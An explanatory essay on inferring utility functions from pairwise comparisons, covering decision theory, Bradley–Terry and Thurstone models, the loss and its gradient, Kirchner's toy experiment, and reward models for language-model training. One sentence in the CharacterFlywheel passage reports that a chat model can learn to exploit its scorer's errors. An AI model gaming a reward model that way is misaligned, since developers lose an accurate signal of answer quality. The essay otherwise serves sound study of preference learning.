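# Learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons with neural networks, and what this assumes about the space of outcomes

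## Outcomes, preferences, lotteries and utility functions

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people value from the choices they make. With pairwise comparisons, a person looks at many pairs of things and says which one in each pair is better. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, then learns to score each thing so that the winners mostly score higher than the losers. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to reduce the function's errors. After training, the network will score anything in the right format, including things nobody ever compared. Developers of language models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model using human judgements of its answers.

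The idea behind the scores comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences and beliefs ought to fit together. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of a single number, called utility. In 2022 Jan Kirchner, then a PhD student in computational neuroscience, wrote a forum post asking whether a person's utility function could be computed by following the proof. He decided that it could not, and trained a small network on comparisons instead. He also suggested that a "basis" of simple outcomes might be enough, with all the others built out of it. This led to an objection in the comments and an argument about whether outcomes can be added together.

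### Preferences and their order

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described in enough detail to compare it with another. A preference relation records the results of such comparisons for one person. A ≾ B means that the person finds B at least as good as A. The person strictly prefers B if A ≾ B holds but B ≾ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold.

Decision theorists usually require this relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A.

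It is not obvious that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is far from clear that a sensible person must have a view. Completeness is easier to accept when the options are all of one kind, such as investment portfolios. For economists who define preference as choice, completeness follows automatically, because a person who has to pick will pick. When the data come from a form with two buttons, the form yields an answer for every pair, whether or not the person had a preference.

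The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose somebody finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

Critics can still point to preferences that go in a circle. Someone comparing cars might judge one pair by speed, the next by safety and the third by beauty, and end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The philosopher John Broome answers that the value of a fully specified option should not depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the person sees a car, that change belongs in the description of the car. This removes the circle, but anyone free to redescribe the options can make almost any pattern of choices look consistent, and requiring consistency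 then rules out almost nothing. Someone has to decide how finely to describe outcomes before any scoring starts.

### From an order to a scale

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function that represents a person's preferences exists exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. These utilities are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, then Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 2 and 900.

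Utilities that represent only the order of outcomes can't be meaningfully averaged. Suppose one lottery gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers are as legitimate as the old ones, but the averages are now 3 and 5, and the second lottery looks better.

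To get distances as well as order, decision theorists bring in lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. Offer the holidaymaker a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they can't decide. Say that happens at 3/4. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and on the assumption that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes,

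u(Bangkok) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The two scales differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do (here the second is four times the first, plus one). Utility measured this way is called interval or cardinal utility. The choice of zero and unit is always arbitrary, so Bangkok has no absolute amount of utility. We also can't compare two people's numbers, even if they rank every holiday and every lottery the same way, because the same range might run from torment to bliss for one person and from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

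### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, they can be represented by a utility function in which a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other two are continuity and independence.

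Continuity means that if B lies between a worse outcome A and a better outcome C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in a lottery, without changing the rest of the lottery, never makes the lottery worse.

The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility,

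EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The outcomes in the theorem are a bare list. Nothing in it requires that one outcome be made of others, or that outcomes have sizes, parts or positions in a space.

Some people object to continuity because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The economist Maurice Allais raised a harder problem for independence in the 1950s. In his example, a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize, and a person chooses first between lotteries L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

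| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, but no utility function fits both choices. Once the 66 tickets with equal prizes cancel, preferring L2 to L1 requires that 0.34 u($2400) be greater than 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2500). Preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. One can reconcile these choices with the theorem by including regret in the outcome, so that getting $0 when one could have had $2400 for certain counts as a different outcome from getting $0 otherwise. This is the same move Broome makes with the cars, and it has the same drawback.

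### Kirchner's recipe

The proof of the theorem is constructive, so it gives a procedure for building the utility function as well as proving that one exists. Kirchner took it as a recipe. The first step is to list all the elementary outcomes. The second is to order them from worst to best, giving the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The last is to calibrate each outcome in between by finding the lottery between worst and best that the person considers exactly as good.

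In his example the worst outcome is stubbing a toe and the best is an ice cream sandwich, with a mushroom risotto somewhere between. The person chooses between the risotto for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the toe and a 90% chance of the sandwich. They take the gamble. The experimenter raises the chance of the toe bit by bit until the answer changes, which in the example happens at 45%. At that point the gamble and the risotto are equally good, so

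u(risotto) = 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.55.

Kirchner's post gives the risotto a utility of about 0.45, but that is the chance of the stubbed toe. The utility is the chance of the sandwich, about 0.55. Although the two numbers are close here, using the wrong probability reverses the whole scale. Suppose a person would give up a dull dish for the gamble until the chance of the toe reached 90%. The dish's utility is 0.1, but the wrong probability would give it 0.9, well above the risotto.

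Kirchner did not think anyone could carry the recipe out, and he was right about that.

Nobody can list every outcome, because there are too many and some have never occurred to anyone. Kirchner worried that these might include the best outcomes, which people overlook because they seem too good to be true or too strange. Decision theorists study this problem under the name "unawareness". A person who suspects there are outcomes they haven't thought of may want to estimate roughly how likely and how good those are. One proposal, from Simon Grant and John Quiggin and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to reason from past occasions when something unforeseen happened. This could help with a decision, but it doesn't identify the missing outcomes.

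Ordering fails because people are inconsistent. A sorting algorithm treats every answer as correct, so a single mistaken comparison can leave the list in the wrong order, and few people are sure whether they prefer a risotto or a pair of shoes. One commenter pointed out that calibration needs only the worst and best outcomes, so most of the sorting is unnecessary. Kirchner agreed, but liked having the sorted list as a fallback if calibration proved impossible. Looking for only those two outcomes doesn't solve the more basic problem of inconsistency, because a person with circular preferences may have no worst or best outcome.

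Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times together with choice frequencies to separate real violations of transitivity from slips of attention. In two datasets they found that a substantial proportion of the violations were genuine, and that no model combining transitive preferences with noisy choices could account for them. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, cite studies in which people's preferences changed systematically when the experimenter changed only the set of options shown, and they conclude that a fixed number per option is the wrong model of what people want. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that work on training language models from preference labels relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a single score, although "essentially none" of the theorem's conditions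 hold there. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

Calibration requires patience. Even if the experimenter halves the remaining range with each question, placing one outcome to the nearest percentage point takes about seven questions, and every outcome on the list has to be placed this way. The answers also may not measure what the method requires, because each question compares a sure thing with a gamble, as Allais's choice between L1 and L2 does. If people give extra weight to certainty, the risotto's 0.55 reflects both how much they like risotto and how much they dislike gambling, and a different set of lotteries could yield a different number.

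### Two ways out

Kirchner's post suggests in a parenthesis that people might not have to list every outcome, only a basis. A basis is a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that can be scaled and added to make every other vector in a space. Putting outcomes into such a space requires an embedding, a map that turns a word, a text or an outcome into a vector, usually placing things with similar meanings close together. People would then score the basis, and the other scores would be calculated from those. Kirchner suspected that ordinary language was too imprecise for this, wondered whether a programming language might work better, called it an open problem and continued with a toy domain.

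The commenter who objected to the basis doubted both that outcomes form a space of this kind and that utility would respect its structure if they did. He proposed a method that doesn't require finding a basis: sample some outcomes, have someone label which is better in some of the pairs, train a network to predict utilities from those labels, and then run it on any other outcome. Another reader asked why Kirchner had used a network when a table with one number per outcome would have fitted his toy data. Kirchner conceded that a network was overkill for the toy data, but a table has no entry for outcomes left out of it, and he said that networks generalize better.

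De Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a value generalization problem, in which people care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. He thinks the prediction can succeed because human values have a generative structure that lets one infer some of them from others, and he argues that the widespread use of simple utility functions hides this structure. The theorem's list of outcomes, with a number beside each, has no such structure. If a network scores a new outcome accurately, the structure must come from how the outcomes were described to it and from the kinds of function it tends to fit.

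## Turning comparisons into scores

A sorting algorithm treats every answer as correct. One can instead assume that some answers are mistakes, specify how likely a mistake is for each pair, and find the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Psychologists and statisticians developed this method long before anyone used it with neural networks.

### Noise on each utility

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published the first version in 1927. Suppose each outcome has a fixed utility, but a person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. The impression of outcome A is then

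U(A) = u(A) + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The person compares the two impressions and picks the higher. Usually this is the outcome with the higher utility, but when two utilities are close, the noise can reverse the answer.

How often it does so depends on the difference between the impressions. If the noise on A is independent of the noise on B, the difference is normal too. Its mean is u(B) − u(A) and its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The person picks B whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

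P(B over A) = Φ( (u(B) − u(A)) / (σ√2) ).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. If the two utilities are equal, the person picks B with probability Φ(0) = ½. If σ = 1 and B's utility is higher by 1, the person picks B about 76% of the time.

Kirchner's post uses the error function, erf, where it should use Φ. The error function alone can't be a probability, because it runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the utilities are equal. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the correct expression, ½ + ½ erf((u(B) − u(A)) / 2σ), which equals the formula above. The mistake is harmless because Kirchner's next step replaces erf with a function that runs from 0 to 1.

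Kirchner attributed the noise to one person's wavering perception. For data pooled from many annotators, Sun and colleagues attribute it to which annotator gets each pair. In their account, each annotator has fixed biases and would always give the same answer to the same question. The mathematics is the same, but the scores now describe the group, and an annotator who disagrees with them hasn't made a mistake.

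### From the bell curve to the logistic function

There is no simple formula for Φ, which makes it awkward to work with. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that avoids it. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that B beats A is B's share of their combined strength, p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. To get scores that can take any value, write each strength as an exponential, p = eᵘ, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of B's score:

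P(B over A) = e^u(B) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(B) − u(A))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, S(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

Kirchner introduced the logistic function as an approximation to the normal curve. If Thurstone's σ is about 1.2, the two probabilities never differ by much more than one percentage point. The logistic formula is exact if the noise on each utility instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood in a year. According to Sun and colleagues, people prefer the logistic version because it fits data better and is easier to handle.

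The two models differ when the scores are far apart. At a score difference of 6, the logistic model gives the lower-scored outcome about a 1 in 400 chance of being preferred, while the matching normal model gives it roughly 1 in 5,000. People sometimes click carelessly when labeling, and a wrong click on an easy pair distorts the scores more under the normal model, because that model gives such a click a much lower probability.

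Both versions so far assume that the noise on each option is independent, which can be false. A hungry person may overrate both the risotto and the ice cream sandwich. The shared error cancels when they compare the two, so their answer will be more reliable than the model implies. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, addresses this by giving the noise on all the options a joint normal distribution with correlations. Reward modelling for language models mostly omits these correlations and uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula.

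### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the current scores fit the labels, called the loss. For each labelled pair, call the winner "good" and the loser "bad". The model gives the label a probability of S(u_good − u_bad). Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs gives the probability of the whole data set, and the best scores are those that make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

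L = −log S(u_good − u_bad) = log(1 + exp(u_bad − u_good)).

This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for any network trained on yes-or-no questions. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives a longer form, −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P), where y is 1 if the second item won and 0 if the first did. One of the two terms is always zero, so this reduces to the expression above.

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging. Suppose one set of scores gives the labels of two pairs probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.5 both times. But the probability of getting both labels is 0.25 under the first set and about 0.01 under the second, so the first fits far better, and averaging the logarithms reflects this difference.

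The gradient is the list of derivatives that tells the training algorithm which way to move each number. Write P for S(u_good − u_bad). Then

∂L/∂u_good = −(1 − P) and ∂L/∂u_bad = 1 − P.

Training moves each score against its derivative, so the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the same amount. This amount is proportional to 1 − P, the probability that the scores had given to the opposite answer. A label therefore changes the scores more when they had given it a lower probability.

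Suppose B currently scores 1 more than A. The probability that a label favours B is then S(1) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the label favours B, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if it favours A. The table shows the same calculation for other score differences, with the size of the derivative in the last two columns.

| Score difference | Probability that the label agrees | Loss if it agrees | Loss if it disagrees | Derivative if it agrees | Derivative if it disagrees |
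|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The two losses in each row differ by exactly the score difference. The derivative never exceeds 1, which limits how far one absurd label can move the scores. With a step size of 0.1, an agreeing label widens the gap of 1 to about 1.05, and a disagreeing one narrows it to about 0.85. If people compare the same pair many times and favour B in 73.1% of cases, the two effects cancel and the gap stays at 1.

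### One network for both outcomes

So far the scores have been free numbers, one for each outcome. To use a neural network, replace u(A) with f(A), the output of a network that takes a description of A as its input. Training on one pair then goes as follows. The network scores the winner. The same network, with the same weights (its adjustable numbers), scores the loser. The program subtracts one score from the other, computes the loss and works out how each weight w contributed to it:

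∂L/∂w = −(1 − P) × (∂f(good)/∂w − ∂f(bad)/∂w).

The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly and moves to the next pair. Diagrams often show two networks side by side, but there is only one set of weights. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* uses the usual name for this arrangement, a Siamese network. After training, the network can score a single outcome as well as predict the result of a comparison.

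Sharing the weights guarantees that an outcome gets the same score whether it comes first or second in the pair. Swapping the two outcomes flips the sign of the difference between their scores, so the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. Sharing the weights also rules out cycles in the predictions, because the scores are numbers and numbers have an order.

A network that reads both outcomes together has none of these guarantees. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chat models already in public use, trains both kinds. The "pointwise" model scores each answer separately. The "pairwise" model reads two answers at once, with the better one placed first or second at random, and classifies which is better. A pairwise model could favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and it cannot score a single answer. The developers used the pointwise scores to train the chat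 model, and used both models to estimate how often its answers beat the alternatives, partly because a chat model can learn to exploit the errors of whatever scores it.

In the simplest case, f is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. The score difference is then the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two outcomes' features, and the method reduces to logistic regression. Sun and colleagues trace this version to Springall (1973). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the neural version as logistic regression on reward differences, with a network supplying the rewards. The network can be any function of the features, including a nonlinear one. The derivation only subtracts one score from another, so it doesn't require that outcomes can be added, or that the utility of two things together is the sum of their separate utilities.

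### From backgammon to language models

In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon network on pairs of positions, using experts' choices of move to determine which position was better. He called this comparison training. In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues published RankNet, which applied the logistic loss to pairs of search results. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one, and a network trained on these choices supplied the reward for the learning agent. Kirchner noted that his loss was the same as the one in this line of work, though he preferred to arrive at it from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

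The method is still much the same in 2026. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The transformer reads a prompt and an answer one token at a time (tokens are words or pieces of words), and only its output at the last token is used as the score. The labels usually come from human annotators, a language model with careful instructions, or both.

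Developers usually build this network from a trained language model. In the default design that Lambert describes, they add a small linear layer at the end. The language model turns the text into a long vector, and the added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Training usually adjusts the language model as well as the added layer, so the vector can also change to make the scores fit the comparisons.

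Lambert also notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because repeated passes lead the model to memorise the labels. When annotators rank several answers to one prompt, each ranking yields many pairs, such as 36 from nine answers. OpenAI had to average all the pairs from one prompt into a single update when training InstructGPT, because scattering them through the data also led the model to memorise the labels.

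A label that records only the winner also omits how strongly someone preferred it. For Llama 2, Meta's developers restored some of this information by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss. If two answers were rated 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the loss would stay high until the winner's score led by more than 3. They dropped the margin in Llama 3 because it helped less after they scaled up the data. *To Go Far, Go Together* keeps the loss unchanged and fits a separate model to each user's comparisons, producing a bank of reward models instead of one.

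### Kirchner's toy experiment

Kirchner tested the method on a minimal problem, a list of elements with a known order from worst to best. He represented each element as a vector at right angles to all the others. In the simplest such encoding, the third element's vector has a 1 in the third place and 0 everywhere else. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network of a few connected layers, turned each vector into a score. A program, rather than people, supplied the comparisons.

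With perfectly consistent labels, the loss on the comparisons was close to zero after 20,000 steps. After 250,000 steps, the scores rose in the right order and by roughly equal amounts from each element to the next. The labels gave only the order of the elements, not the distances between them, so the equal spacing can't have come from the labels. Kirchner also tried lists of several lengths, and the running time seemed to grow in proportion to the number of elements, although he suspected it actually grew faster.

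He then added noise to the labels. He describes 10% of the choices as random in the text, but gives a 10% chance of inverting the preference in the figure caption. Random choices would invert only about 5% of the preferences, because a coin toss matches the true preference half the time. The network still recovered the order. Its loss couldn't have been near zero this time, because if each label has a fresh 10% chance of being inverted whenever a pair is compared, no scores can bring the average loss below 0.325.

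This result is better than it may look, because the noise didn't match the model. Under Thurstone's assumptions or Bradley and Terry's, people often confuse neighbouring outcomes and hardly ever confuse the worst with the best. Kirchner's program made both errors equally often. The order still came out right because the correct answer had a large majority for every pair. But a majority only helps if each pair comes up many times with independent errors, and Kirchner doesn't say whether his did. If a person answers each question only once, the network gets one label per pair, right or wrong, and mistakes can only be corrected by the labels on other pairs.

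In the last version, the labels followed the order except for a loop, which joined elements 3 and 4 in one run and elements 3 and 7 in another. No set of scores can satisfy every comparison in a loop. The network still learned a reasonable approximation of the order, and the scores near the loop were squashed together. Kirchner found this the most exciting result. If people confuse two outcomes because they are almost equally good, the gap between their scores might measure how close they are in value, which would make the lottery questions unnecessary. This depends on what the distances between fitted scores mean.

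He listed several questions for later work, including what share of the possible pairs the network needs to be trained on and how inconsistent the preferences can get before the scores are useless. For the question about inconsistency, Jan Kirchner later suggested comparing the fitted scores with a baseline that flips a coin for every pair. This baseline has a loss of 0.693, shown in the first row of the table above. If the person were choosing by coin toss, no scores could do better than that on new answers.

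### Would a table do as well?

The table that one reader proposed would have given the same results, because the loss and gradient don't change and the table can represent any order of the elements. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what advantage the network had over something like the Elo rating system from chess.

Elo is very nearly this method with a table of player ratings in place of a neural network. A logistic function of the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result. After a game, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's predicted probability of winning and K is a fixed step size. This is the gradient step from above applied to two entries in the table, and only the units differ. A score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so with K = 20, a favourite who leads by that much gains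 about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

Table methods can also show how uncertain a ranking is, which Kirchner's network could not. *Fullrank Bayesian Noisy Sorting*, a tool from 2025, gives each item one hidden rating under models such as Bradley–Terry and samples many sets of ratings that fit the comparisons. The more these samples differ, the less certain the ranking is. One of its motivating examples, a person who prefers one food to another but only on 80% of days, is close to Kirchner's problem. For a short list with plenty of comparisons, this tool is better than a network that gives a single answer.

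Kirchner granted that he should have included an Elo baseline, but he again defended the network on the ground that it generalises. A new chess player starts at a default Elo rating, such as 1500, regardless of what is known about them, and keeps it until they play. A network can score a new item using its similarity to the items it trained on.

How much this matters depends on the data. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model, chatbot arenas and reward modelling. In an arena, people vote between the answers of two chatbots. They cite 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot on average. A table of scores is enough there, because nobody needs a score for a chatbot that has never competed. Reward modelling typically has half as many comparisons as answers, which means each answer appears in only one pair. A table fitted to such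 data would put every winner above its own loser but couldn't compare answers from different pairs. It would fail on the answers in the data as well as on new ones. More careful fitting wouldn't fix this, because the scores have to depend on features that the answers share.

Kirchner's reply is a good argument for networks, but his experiment doesn't support it. He trained and tested on the same elements, and he encoded them as vectors at right angles to each other. These vectors are all equally far apart, so element 5 is no more like element 6 than like element 60, and the network had nothing to generalise from. If he had left an element out of training, its score would have come partly from weights that still had their random starting values, because no other element would have used them. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models on comparisons kept out of training.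 Testing Kirchner's claim would require keeping out whole elements, not just comparisons, and using inputs that describe what the elements are like.

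## What the fitted scores mean

Suppose a trained network scores the stubbed toe −3, the risotto 0 and the ice cream sandwich 3. The order is right, but the scores also put the risotto exactly halfway between the other two. Whether this spacing means anything depends on the labels. If the labels never contradict each other, the spacing comes from the training procedure. If people sometimes change their answers, the spacing reflects how often they do. If their preferences go in a circle, no scores fit all the labels, and the spacing is a compromise between them.

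*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) groups together all the reward functions that would have produced the same data. No amount of additional data of the same kind can distinguish between the functions in a group. This is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same decision in the intended use, so the same fitted scores can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

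### Labels without mistakes

If a person always prefers B to A, the loss on that pair is log(1 + e^−d), where d is B's score minus A's. This loss keeps falling as d grows and never reaches zero, so no value of d is best. Likewise, once the scores for a whole list put every pair in the right order, doubling them all lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite scores maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

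Training pushes the scores apart for as long as it runs, though more and more slowly. With plain gradient descent on one pair, a large gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so running ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to the gap. The size of the scores therefore depends mostly on when training stopped.

The relative spacing of the scores also comes from the training. For example, a table of scores for three elements might have a lower gap of 1 and an upper gap of 3, and be trained on one label for each pair with a step size of 0.1. Under these scores, the wrong answer has probability 0.27 on the lower pair and 0.05 on the upper pair, so the label on the lower pair moves the scores more. The middle score rises towards the upper one. After one update the gaps are about 1.05 and 2.98, and further updates continue to make them more equal.

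If all the scores start at zero, the gaps between consecutive scores are equal from the first update. Each element's score changes in proportion to its wins minus its losses, and this difference goes up by two from each element to the next.

This explains the evenly spaced scores in Kirchner's plot. A network's updates are less regular than a table's because the elements share some weights, but his encoding treated all the elements alike, so nothing in the input would make one gap larger than another. Any values with the same order would have produced the same result. Whether the risotto were worth 0.1 or 0.9 on the lottery scale, a person who made no mistakes would give the same labels, and the network would put it near the middle. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons determine only the order. Developers can stop the scores from growing by adding a penalty for large ones,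 but then the strength of the penalty determines their size.

### Labels with mistakes

Mistakes give the loss a minimum. If people prefer B to A in a share p of comparisons, the best score difference for that pair is the one at which the model also predicts p:

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

The gap between two outcomes' scores is the log-odds of choosing the higher-scored one. A 60% majority gives a gap of 0.41, a 90% majority gives 2.20 and a 99% majority gives 4.60. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, but doubling the scores changes the predicted probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, while the noise in the choices sets the unit. A person with the same utilities and half the noise would get scores twice as far apart.

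Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way converges on the true reward, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the noise is logistic and that the reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a known embedding. The difference in reward between two outcomes is hardest to estimate when nearly all choices favor the same one. An error of 0.001 in the estimated probability shifts the estimated difference by 0.004 when choices are evenly split, but by about 0.1 when 99% favor the same outcome. The comparisons should therefore be between outcomes of fairly similar value.

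Kirchner hoped that gaps of this kind could replace the lottery questions. In a footnote, he expected the difference in utility to be proportional to the probability of confusing two outcomes. But people confuse outcomes less as the difference in value grows, and under the Bradley–Terry model the two are related by the log-odds formula rather than proportionally. Even with this correction, the noise must be equally large for every pair and independent of what the outcomes are.

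Neither is likely. Suppose someone prefers the risotto to the stubbed toe 999 times in a thousand, and the ice cream sandwich to the risotto 60% of the time. The gaps between the fitted scores are then 6.91 and 0.41. With the toe at 0 and the sandwich at 1, the risotto comes out at 0.94, but the lotteries in Kirchner's example put it at 0.55. The person hasn't made an error in either experiment. They almost always choose a meal over a pain, but their choice between two foods depends on how hungry they are and what they had for lunch. The comparisons measure how reliably a person chooses one outcome over another, while the lotteries measure what risks they would take to get it. The two can differ in any way that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

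Similarity between outcomes also distorts the gaps between scores. If travellers can choose between a holiday in Bangkok and the same holiday plus a free coffee, perhaps 99% take the coffee, which gives a gap of 4.60. If 70% of them prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, the gap between the two cities is only 0.85. On this scale, a coffee is worth more than five times as much as going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok. The scores also predict that 98% would choose Bangkok with a coffee over Cardiff, though the coffee would probably change very few people's minds.

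Kirchner's experiments couldn't have tested his idea, because the noise he added was the same for every pair and so contained no information about how far apart the outcomes were in utility. Skalse and colleagues find that logistic noise reveals more than the order of outcomes, but that many other kinds of noise, including a constant error rate, do not.

### Data that don't fit the model

The holiday example violates the Bradley–Terry model, which we can check by multiplying odds. Under the model, the odds of C over A equal the odds of C over B times the odds of B over A. If Kirchner's program inverts 10% of preferences, the odds are 9 to 1 for every pair, including C over A. But if the odds are 9 to 1 for both C over B and B over A, the model requires odds of 81 to 1 for C over A.

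Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general condition for the model to fit exactly, which is that each outcome has a positive strength such that, in every pair that occurs in the data, the ratio of wins equals the ratio of strengths. If no such strengths exist, minimising the loss gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in average Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much worse one set of probabilities predicts the data than the true set does, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

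These weights can change the scores a lot. For example, suppose 90% of the labels are correct for every pair of three elements from Kirchner's program. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit puts neighbours 1.63 apart. It predicts 84% correct labels for neighbours and 96% for the two ends, but the true rate is 90% for both. If the pair at the ends appears ten times as often as each of the others, the gap between neighbours falls to 1.18, even though the underlying preferences are the same.

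A perfect fit can also reveal little about preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model always fits if each pair consists of a winner from one source and a loser from another, drawn independently. Developers can produce such data with one generator of good answers and one of bad answers. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the good generator is to produce it than the bad one. If the good generator is nine times likelier to produce it, the score is 2.20, even if the generators' designers would hardly mind getting the bad answer instead.

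The comparisons must also connect the outcomes to each other. If people compare foods only with foods and holidays only with holidays, one can add 5 to the score of every food without changing the loss. The data then can't determine whether a particular food scores higher than a particular holiday. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of how well the comparisons connect the outcomes, and prove that their bound on the error grows as this measure falls. They tested this on 16 synthetic items with a small network. Accuracy was reliably low when the data was poorly connected, but not always high when it was well connected. In another experiment they spread the true scores out evenly without changing their order. The network then recovered the order from fewer comparisons, because there were no longer any near-ties.

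Language model developers usually ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, so the labels don't set a common zero for the scores of answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason for this restriction. They argue that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in value, which makes the pairs easier to label correctly. In their worked example, annotators get about 67% of labels right, rising to 84% if the variance of the answers' values is ten times as large. Their argument assumes that people can sensibly compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

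### When order is enough

The spacing between scores may not matter for many purposes. Sun and colleagues point out that if the task is to pick the best of several answers, any scores in the right order lead to the same choice. They call this requirement order consistency. The Bradley–Terry model meets it, but fitting the model also involves estimating the preference probabilities, which is potentially harder.

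Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the score, and training doesn't require processing answers in pairs. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, and conclude that the classifier is a workable alternative. Their theory assumes that annotators are more accurate when the true difference in value is larger. The free coffee is a counterexample, because almost everyone gets that comparison right even though the difference in value is tiny.

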